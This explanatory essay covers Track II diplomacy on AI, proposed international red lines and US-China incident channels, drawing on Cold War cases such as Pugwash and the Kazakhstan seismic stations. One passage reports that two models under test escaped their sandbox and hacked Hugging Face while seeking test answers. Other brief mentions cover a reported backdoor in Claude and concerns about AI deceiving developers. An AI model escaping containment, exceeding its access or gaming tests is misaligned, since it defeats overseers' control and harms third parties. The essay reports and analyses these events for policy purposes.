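# Track II dialogues, international red lines on AI and emergency communication between states

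## Unofficial talks, red lines and emergency channels: the basic ideas

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts, scientists or former officials from different countries who do not speak for their governments. Such talks on artificial intelligence (AI) have helped put two proposals before governments. One is that states should agree on red lines, limits on the use or development of AI that nobody may cross. The other is that states should open emergency channels, so that the first country to learn that an AI system has caused serious harm, or nearly done so, can quickly warn the others. The United States and China, which lead the world in building advanced AI, agreed in September 2026 to create such a channel.

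### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats number the tracks by how official the participants are. Track I means official talks between governments, commonly about trade. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two presidents endorsed a 30-billion-dollar reciprocal tariff reduction negotiated by their trade teams, and gave instructions to carry it out, according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a summary of the visit by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

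In track 1.5 talks, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts. For example, an official from a transport ministry might attend a closed weekend seminar with foreign engineers, where everyone understands that the official's remarks are not the ministry's position. In *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Jennifer Staats explains that this format lets officials go beyond their talking points, try out a half-formed idea on the other side before it enters the policy process, and keep talking if the official negotiations collapse.

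Track II dialogues exclude serving officials. In October 2025, for example, American and Chinese former officials met people from universities, think tanks and industry in Beijing for four days of off-the-record talks on semiconductors and other parts of the digital economy. It was the eighth round of the series. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records what they agreed, but it commits neither government to anything.

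Talks can move from one track to another. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as track II and finished as track I.

R. David Edelman, a former American official, has spent seven years in a track II dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast, he gave two reasons why governments care what people without authority say to each other. Governments have "total deniability in the outcomes", so they can take up an idea or walk away from it. Officials also rarely have time themselves for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of a single problem. But because a government can disown the participants, they cannot promise anything on its behalf.

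With AI there is a further reason, which Xiao Qian, Edelman's counterpart at Tsinghua, calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) treats the gap as a problem for both countries. A meeting of diplomats alone could easily include no one who knows how the systems work.

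### Red lines and managed risks

A red line is a limit that the parties agree must not be crossed under any circumstances. International law treats torture this way. No emergency justifies it, and a state cannot defend one case by showing that it rarely tortures people. Most regulation instead manages risk, which means weighing costs against benefits, adjusting the rules and accepting the harm that remains. Governments know that cars will kill people every year, for example, and they use speed limits, seat belts and driving tests to hold the number down.

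The same contrast holds for AI. A company that filters its chatbot's answers to make fraud harder is managing a risk, and it knows that some fraudsters will get through. A treaty that barred states from letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would draw a red line. Negotiators who disagree about a managed risk can often settle on a level between their positions. A red line needs a definition precise enough to show whether anyone has crossed it, because a single crossing is a violation.

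Proposed red lines on AI differ in what they forbid. A use line limits what people or states may do with AI, as in the nuclear example. Xiao suggests that the two governments explore a softer version, voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A capability line limits what an AI system may be able or inclined to do, such as copying itself without human approval. A development line limits how companies or states may build AI systems, for example by forbidding training above a set scale without agreed safeguards. States that break a use line normally do so deliberately, but a developer can cross a capability line by accident and may find out only when someone tests the finished system.

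Capability and development lines mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As the technology improves, a rule based on what this year's frontier models can do may soon cover dozens of ordinary ones.

Whatever a red line forbids, the parties will want verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. They might examine how a military commands its weapons to verify a red line on AI use, or what happens inside data centers to verify one on AI development.

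### How one country's AI can harm another

The most familiar way for AI built in one country to harm another is through criminals and terrorists, who can use a model to break into a hospital's computers or get help with a biological weapon. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains when they succeed, which is probably why Xiao sees misuse by nonstate actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Edelman also reports that both countries worry about such groups acquiring AI capabilities for biological attacks and hacking.

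Theft makes this worse. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Thieves who copy the file can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't watch what they do or close their accounts. They can also retrain it to answer requests that it used to refuse. The robbed company may be the only one to know about the theft, while the people in danger live somewhere else. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent addressed this kind of spread after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he said that talks with China would look for practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

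A malfunction can also do harm because another government mistakes it for an attack. In Xiao's account, an AI system issues a false warning, misclassifies something or takes an unintended cyber action. The other government sees only the effect and has little time or information to tell a fault from a hostile act. If it already distrusts its rival, it may retaliate against an accident.

A government can be slow to find the cause of a failure even in its own systems. On November 13, 2026, a reported telecommunications failure stopped all flights in the United States. When a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether AI might be involved, he replied, "You just cannot rule out anything at this point" (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). If a few hours of similar uncertainty came during a military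 standoff, officials would have to guess at the cause and would have strong reasons to assume the worst.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A system that acts over the internet can reach a foreign computer as easily as one nearby. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI established that its models were responsible.

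Both companies are American, and they could investigate together. If the target had been a firm in Shanghai, its engineers could at best have traced the intruder to an American company. They would have had no quick way to learn that no American had sent it, so they could have mistaken a loss of control for an attack.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. People dispute the exact boundary, but the July break-in clearly counts. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an online incident monitor, a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack that compromised another company's infrastructure. The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, and it does not treat the monitor's entries as its official view. Slower harms, such as the loss of jobs to AI, may matter as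 much in the end, but they don't require emergency communication.

An incident channel is a standing arrangement for countries to warn one another of AI incidents. Each country designates an office, called a point of contact, that must receive and answer messages at any hour. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the planned US-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison may mislead because it suggests a direct line between two leaders. Xiao proposed starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism.

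### Why the United States and China dominate the subject

Bessent calls the United States and China the "AI superpowers" but insists that America leads. That lead is too small for Washington to set terms alone. Xiao recalls that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close Chinese models had come. A prohibition that excluded either country would not bind many of the developers most able to violate it.

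Both governments also describe AI as something to win. Trump has said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", using his administration's new name for AI, and that there would probably be no second place. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by announcing a race that America intends to win. China's public language is less blunt, but Beijing answered American talk of sanctions on Chinese AI companies with accusations of "AI hegemonism".

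In a race of that kind, a ban requires each side to give up something that the other might secretly keep. The more valuable the forbidden capability, the more a cheat stands to gain, and the less either side will rely on a promise it cannot check. Warning a rival about an accident is difficult for a different reason. The government that reports it admits a failure and may also reveal how advanced its systems are and where they are weak. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raises this concern even about unofficial talks, calling it "unintended capabilities disclosure". The government that receives the warning must decide whether to believe a rival who says that the damage was an accident.

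Xiao lists several recent events that have given each side reasons to suspect the other. Americans argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled leading US models, that is, trained their own systems on those models' output. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba then barred its staff from using it. In the US Senate, opinion on talking to Beijing does not follow party lines. Of the three senators Semafor quoted, Republican James Lankford supported a dialogue, Democrat Andy Kim was open to one, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal expected it to end in the theft of intellectual property.

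Edelman argues for talking even without trust, and says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has rested on "mutual interest", chiefly the fear of stumbling into a conflict that neither country wants. Mutual interest seems a sound basis for exchanging warnings, which can help both sides even if they remain enemies. It is a weaker basis for a ban, because a state may want everyone else to obey a rule but want an exception for itself.

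### "Super intelligence" in American documents

American statements from late 2026 use a confusing term, "super intelligence", or SI. On September 22 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that it would replace "artificial intelligence" in US documents. An executive order followed a week later, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "era of Super Intelligence".

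Researchers and companies usually reserve "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Trump's order gives the two-word version a far wider meaning. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it covers whatever US law already counted as artificial intelligence. That means roughly any machine-based system, even a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set.

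So an American reference to an "SI incident" means an AI incident, not necessarily one involving machines cleverer than people. But when Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2026 for a ban on superintelligence, he did mean machines cleverer than people. American usage is also inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the websites of federal departments, and California has ordered its agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

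The difference already appears in diplomatic statements. The White House announced that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and described a channel for "SI incidents", as Berkowitz reported. Xinhua's English text of the same understandings describes a channel for "AI incidents" and does not use the new term. Both phrases cover the same technology, so this mismatch is harmless, but a mismatch over what counts as an incident would not be.

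### Three connected questions

The answers to three questions affect one another: what unofficial talks have achieved, whether states can agree on prohibitions, and what a fast warning requires. Talks can supply definitions, and the Brookings-Tsinghua group has produced parallel glossaries of AI terms, according to Brookings. At a round in Munich in February 2026, its members also tried to clarify the terminology around "loss of control", according to CISS (2026), the Tsinghua center that co-hosts the dialogue.

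A red line uses such definitions to state what is forbidden. States use an emergency channel to deal with incidents that happen anyway, including accidents that break no rule and attacks by groups that never signed one. The duty officer at a point of contact needs clear terms as much as a treaty lawyer does, and has much less time to argue about them. But track II participants by definition have no official authority, so a glossary they agree on in Munich helps that officer only if someone with authority adopts it.

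## How track II talks can influence governments, and the Cold War evidence

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and William Davidson, a psychiatrist, named track II diplomacy in a 1981 magazine article, "Foreign Policy According to Freud". They expected it to work because adversaries can respond to goodwill and reason. By 1987 Montville had a more practical purpose in mind. As he recalls in *Track Two Diplomacy*, unofficial participants would assist official leaders, but could never replace them, by exploring possible solutions privately and without bargaining. Specialists such as Peter Jones, whose textbook supplies the definition of track II that IAPS uses, call the movement of ideas from the talks to governments "transfer".

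Track II talks could influence governments in at least five ways. First, unofficial participants can test an idea that their governments would be embarrassed to propose. Suppose a Soviet physicist asks an American colleague whether Washington might settle for three inspections a year. If the American says no, neither government has made or rejected an offer. Second, participants can agree on what terms mean before negotiators need them. Third, some participants later take office, bringing their knowledge and contacts with them. Fourth, private contacts can still carry messages when official contact stops. Fifth, scientists can build or measure something that officials have no time or permission to attempt.

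The Cold War offers some evidence on all five, but its quality varies a great deal.

### Pugwash and the test ban

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat. Everyone on board became ill and one man died. The following year, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto calling for dialogue between East and West, and in 1957 a steel magnate paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to meet on his estate in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. That meeting led to the Pugwash Conferences. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses what historians have since learned about them. Officially, members attended as individuals and not for their governments.

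A nuclear test ban was an early subject, and underground testing was the hard part. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", to reduce the number of visits needed. Within months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, officially proposed them. But he offered three stations, and the Federation of American Scientists reported in March 1963 that the United States wanted at least seven to ten, and only as a supplement to inspections. The two sides never resolved this disagreement, and their Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

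An unofficial idea thus quickly reached the negotiations but failed there. It is much harder to credit Pugwash with the treaty that did result. The historian John Krige, a reviewer in the 2019 forum, points out that the State Department's short history of the treaty links its origins to public alarm about fallout. Governments also used their own scientists. According to the National Security Archive, an official Conference of Experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how to detect tests from air samples, sound, ground vibrations and electromagnetic signals.

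### Missile defence

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to think that such defences could speed up the arms race even if they did not work. An attacker could defeat them with fairly simple countermeasures, such as decoys, but a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would still build more missiles to get through.

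American scientists were making the first of these arguments to Soviet colleagues by 1964, according to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989). Jeremy Stone, a mathematician, travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. The Soviet participants did not accept the logic of mutual deterrence at first, and Evangelista and colleagues describe how hard the Americans worked to persuade them. This is probably the clearest Cold War case of unofficial talks building a shared vocabulary, though not everyone shared it. Some Japanese members thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the Russell-Einstein manifesto.

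A 1983 letter provides some evidence that these conversations contributed to the treaty. In it, a group of Soviet scientists recalled to their American counterparts that American physicists had played key roles in changing senior Soviet physicists' minds (von Hippel, 2013). The letter carries some weight because it comes from the side that changed its view, although people tend to be generous when asking for cooperation, as the scientists were. The same argument also reached the Soviet government officially, when President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary made it directly to the Soviet premier at a summit in 1967.

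The Soviet scientists wrote because President Ronald Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield in space. Their chairman was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, explained the weaknesses of the American designs to the group, and in 1984 its experts advised Moscow to prepare cheap countermeasures rather than copy SDI. Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, was calling missile defence "sheer fantasy" by September. Over the next two years he phased out most of the similar Soviet programs.

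Velikhov already knew that laser defences would struggle, because he was an expert on high-power lasers and had led a critical review of the Soviet proposals in 1983. American influence is easier to see in Soviet negotiating tactics. Gorbachev at first refused deep cuts in nuclear missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. In Moscow in April 1985, Stone told the Soviets that they had the order backwards, because Congress would lose interest in SDI once both countries were disarming. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes his argument at length. Gorbachev dropped the condition in 1987, and that December he and Reagan agreed to eliminate 2,611 land-based missiles. Stone was early in urging this change, but by then one of Gorbachev's advisers and the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov had urged it too.

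### The Dartmouth Conferences

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, started the Dartmouth Conferences, which brought together a broader group of Americans and Soviets, including writers, business leaders and scholars. They were named after the American college that hosted the first one in 1960. The third meeting coincided with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the participants kept talking while their governments prepared for war. Over the next six months Cousins, acting independently of the conference, visited Khrushchev twice and carried messages between him and President John F. Kennedy, including about the disputed inspections. Much of what is known about those visits comes from Cousins himself.

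People also moved between track II talks and government. Harold Saunders helped negotiate the 1978 Camp David agreement between Egypt and Israel as an American official, and joined the Dartmouth talks after leaving government. In the 1980s he and Yevgeny Primakov led a Dartmouth group on regional conflicts. Primakov became Russia's foreign minister in 1996 and prime minister in 1998. Frank von Hippel, the American physicist who worked most closely with Velikhov, went to work in the White House in 1993 after 20 years as what he called an "outsider" (von Hippel, 1995, *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*).

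These careers do not prove that the talks trained future leaders, because organizers invite people who seem likely to become influential, and some of them would have risen anyway. No major treaty can be traced to Dartmouth in the way that the black boxes can be traced to Pugwash. Dartmouth seems mainly to have helped participants get to know each other, which may well be valuable in a crisis but leaves little evidence.

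### The seismic stations in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organization might be interested in checking if the American government wasn't.

They gathered interested groups in Moscow in May 1986. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists run seismic stations together around each country's main test site. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) gives the timetable. Cochran made the proposal on May 22, and by May 28 Velikhov had his government's approval and the two organizations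 had signed an agreement. NRDC raised about a million dollars in three weeks. The first station opened on July 9, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometers from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The team chose instruments that could record high-frequency vibrations, which help tell an explosion from an earthquake.

The speed mattered when Velikhov briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. Many members disliked such one-sided openness, and Gorbachev wondered aloud whether to let the project continue. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry boss, they [the NRDC] are already here!"

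The Soviet Union limited its openness when it resumed testing in February 1987. A military officer flew to each station before every test and sealed the instruments, which at first kept them switched off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the stations were meant to show that nobody was testing in secret, and NRDC was now getting advance notice of tests that Moscow had never announced before.

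The effect on Congress is fairly easy to trace. Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer, attended the Moscow workshop and then worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to halt American nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). The Senate took another six years to agree, and President George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium into law in October 1992. Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

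The link gets weaker with each of these steps. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and its tests in Kazakhstan had ended after two of them leaked radioactive material in 1989 and set off a local protest movement. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) also doubt that verification was ever the real obstacle. They argue that several American administrations wanted to go on developing new warheads and exaggerated doubts about monitoring to avoid saying so. Paine had attended the workshop himself, so he had every reason to emphasize the project's importance. If he is right, the government continued testing even after the scientists had removed its excuse.

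### Who gets the credit

Governments may adopt an idea they would have reached anyway. Showing that a talk made a difference requires knowing what officials would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Soviet leaders had many reasons of their own to limit missile defences in 1972. Evangelista lists several that favoured restraint in general, including rough nuclear parity with the United States, the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War.

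Participants also write most of the history. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, credited Pugwash proposals with helping to produce six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He was writing to persuade the authorities to keep supporting his group, which makes his account weaker evidence than it seems for an internal Soviet document that historians found in an archive.

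Participants' recollections can also soften over time. In 1987 Cochran complained bitterly that the Reagan administration had obstructed the seismic project by limiting Soviet seismologists to seven-day visas and barring them from the American stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring technique. In 2026 he and two co-authors did not mention the visas, and recalled that an NRDC chairman's connections in the same administration had sped up permits for equipment and land. Both accounts can be true, but either one alone would give the wrong impression of how Washington behaved.

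In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista makes the fullest scholarly case that such networks mattered, based partly on Soviet archives. Many observers disagree, thinking that the activists had negligible influence and that Reagan deserves the credit for ending the Cold War. In a review of the book, Herbert Abrams (2001) dismissed the importance of Reagan's "hard line" as "conservative mythology", but he had been a founding vice president of one of the two main organizations in the book. Others decline to judge. Lodovica Clavarino, in the 2019 forum, calls Pugwash's impact probably the hardest question about it, and thinks the historians she was reviewing were perhaps wise to leave it mostly alone.

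Some cases have better evidence. In October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy at a workshop in Washington. He proposed that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power plants, and then published the idea in the New York Times. Von Hippel and colleagues report that from 1993 to 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States, where it supplied about half the fuel for reactors. The link is easier to trace in this case because the idea has a named author, a date and a published text, and the official who heard it soon became the minister in charge. A serving official attended the workshop, which makes this strictly a track 1.5 success and may be part of why it worked.

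### Objections to track II

Critics are right that participants from authoritarian states are not independent. The Chinese Communist Party chose its Pugwash delegates mainly for political suitability, told them what to say and debriefed them afterwards. Soviet authorities controlled who travelled from Eastern Europe. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, von Hippel remembered one member of the Soviet group, who later rose to deputy minister, as a "minder" for politically naive scientists.

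Krige replies that Western delegates weren't very independent either. Jerome Wiesner, a presidential science adviser, needed no coaching because he already shared the US government's views. A more useful reply is that delegates' closeness to power makes it possible for ideas to reach governments. Velikhov mattered because he could walk into Gorbachev's office, and an independent Soviet dissident could not have approved a seismic station. Evangelista suspects that scientists had more direct access to the leadership in Moscow than in Washington, where they competed with many other groups. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have such access today.

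A delegate's friendly words should not be treated as evidence of what the government intends. China attended Pugwash while it was secretly building a nuclear bomb, and stopped attending in 1964, the year it tested one. The historian Gordon Barrett considers its participation a deliberate deception. Krige thinks Barrett is too hostile and has no evidence that the other delegates were fooled.

Talks might also leak sensitive knowledge. Garwin had long criticized SDI in public, but a supporter of the program could still fairly have said that explaining its flaws helped an adversary. With AI, participants could reveal their country's capabilities, and IAPS adds that they could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, which it calls proliferation. It proposes choosing subjects that people can discuss usefully without non-public information about capabilities or how to build such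 systems.

| Theme | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Details of an audit that expose a model's design |
| National regulation | Whether one regulator works better than several | Urgent dangers seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Evidence from unreleased models about what to ban |
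| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect their model weights |
| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Published research on accidents and misuse | New safety problems found inside a company |
| Technical safety | Making different AI systems interact safely | Methods that also make a model more useful |

IAPS also considers it fairly safe to share ways of testing whether a model could evade human oversight. Red lines are relatively safe to discuss because people can argue about what to forbid, as scientists have at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, without revealing what anyone has built.

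The list addresses only part of the objection. Even the choice of subject can reveal information. If one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the other may guess, rightly or wrongly, that laboratories in the first delegation's country have found something alarming. IAPS leaves out espionage, such as a foreign service targeting someone who travels to a meeting. It also admits that the safest conversations may be less productive, since the most informative evidence about new dangers often comes from models the public has not seen.

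The last objection is that talks can stand in for real commitments. A government can send scientists to a conference, point to the dialogue as proof of its good faith and change nothing at home. It may even demand concessions for attending. IAPS notes that American policymakers sometimes complain that they have to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. Technical discussion is especially easy to prolong, because someone can always ask for another study of whether verification would work.

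Montville's reply that track II cannot replace official relations is fair in principle, but a government can still try to use talks as a substitute. It is safer to give nothing in exchange for a meeting and to judge a dialogue by what officials do afterwards. By that standard, the seismic project succeeded within weeks in Moscow, where the government let foreigners put instruments around a nuclear test site, while the US government continued testing for six more years.

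## What the track II dialogues on AI have produced

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, counts 12 track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. Kimmel does not list them. "The West" includes more than the United States, so some of the 12 may have no American participants. They are probably series of talks rather than individual meetings, because one series, run by Brookings and Tsinghua, had held 14 meetings. Such counts can also mix track II with track 1.5.

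### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a peace forum in Beijing. People from Brookings then asked the center's chair, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, about starting a dialogue on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian gave this account in the 2025 Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said he had feared an arms race that could push the two countries into a war neither wanted. He also thought any norms the two agreed on might later spread to other countries, as some nuclear norms had.

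The teams have met about twice a year, in third countries or online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Joe Biden, has led the Americans. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue, the Chinese team includes two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Funding has come from the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire.

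For the first few years the teams published nothing, which Meserole thinks helped people trust each other. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on the ways AI can fail. A country may cut corners on safety if it believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead anyway. The memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers.

The participants also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and made sure nobody could tell which country the weapon belonged to. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. At other times the Chinese team wrote the scenarios, and Schneider found it revealing to compare the concerns each side chose.

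The glossary took longer. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams jointly interpreted 25 of them. They discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", in Munich in February 2024, and the glossary came out that August. The teams compared definitions that the two governments had already published rather than trying to write shared ones, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The glossary is therefore less of an agreement than it sounds, but probably more useful to an official, who needs to know what the other government means by a word. By June 2026, each side had released three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

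The teams agreed that weapons using AI should comply with the laws of war and that people should keep an appropriate degree of control over them. Both governments could accept these points without changing any of their weapons. The teams made less progress on confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to reassure a rival. Xiao blamed falling trust and technological competition.

In January 2026, members of both teams published essays on nonstate actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposed common safety guidelines, so that a terrorist refused by an American model could not switch to a laxer Chinese one, or vice versa. He also wanted the two countries to open AI "hotlines" and share information about people who had tried to misuse models. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings colleague, was less hopeful, because laboratories and computers are much harder to spot than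 the large installations monitored for nuclear arms control.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Most participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks are security specialists, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly for scientists, who end each meeting with a public statement. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won computer science's highest honor, the Turing Award, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. It was held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, with support from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the nonprofit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

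The nonprofit Safe AI Forum now organizes the series with local partners. The Berggruen Institute, which has also paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, was a partner for the Venice meeting. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* include the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research and a researcher from Anthropic. So the dialogues reach at least some of the companies whose models the participants want to regulate.

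| Meeting | Main worry | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Register powerful models, audit their developers and shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Adopt five specific red lines and make developers show that their systems will not cross them |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments with no plan for an AI emergency | Create an international body for emergency preparedness, require proof of safety before release and pay for research on verification |
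| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Set red lines that outsiders can verify and design systems to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists with AI | Protect critical infrastructure, test models before release, share information about threats and screen orders for synthetic DNA |

The Ditchley statement called for red lines but did not say what they should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named five, and six months later IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) discussed the institutions that might enforce them. The scientists also wanted early-warning thresholds to show that a model was approaching a red line before it crossed it.

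Some demands weakened in later statements. At Ditchley and Beijing, the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Venice they asked instead for international research funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, and in London they named no figure. The London text appears in English in a Chinese news release, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It does not use the phrase "red line", and it treats loss of control mostly as a later danger, of which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

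The scientists had good reason to change the subject, because they expected people with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They were still ambitious, and wanted a legal agreement to delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities. But the new subject is easier for governments, because a campaign against hackers and terrorists mainly restrains people that neither Washington nor Beijing likes. A red line restrains the leading developers, and each government wants its own developers to win.

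The scientists presented their Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers. The scientists met senior Chinese officials again in Shanghai. In their accounts of the first four meetings, the organizers mention no similar session with senior American officials, so the series may have had better access in Beijing than in Washington. The accounts also don't include the Chinese officials' names or any promises they made.

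### Thailand and Carnegie

Another unofficial group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same month that the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, and an anonymous former senior official described the meeting in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, which does not name the organizer. The group had worked on AI since about 2018, and its work included a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

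One of its exercises is directly relevant to emergency communication. In the scenario, a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" because its algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly realized that, in a relationship as tense as the real one, nobody would believe Green-Land's explanation unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. So the group began drafting standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. These would require a country to find and fix the cause of an accident before using the weapon again.

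The talks were sometimes uncomfortable. When a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 percent, the Americans asked whether he found a 25 percent risk of an accident acceptable. He responded by asking whether the toll would be one dead American. The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

This group had an unusually direct route to the US government. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. The former official also described visiting old colleagues to "basically debrief over a beer", and hoped the Chinese did the same.

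Scott Singer convenes track II talks between American and Chinese AI experts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He publishes his own advice rather than a text agreed by participants, so the influence of these talks is hard to trace. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he recommended that official talks start with how to test models for extreme risks. He rejected any deal in which Washington would sell China more advanced chips in return for promises about safety.

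AI also comes up in broader dialogues. At the digital economy talks in October 2025, participants discussed AI and proposals for more communication between the two governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

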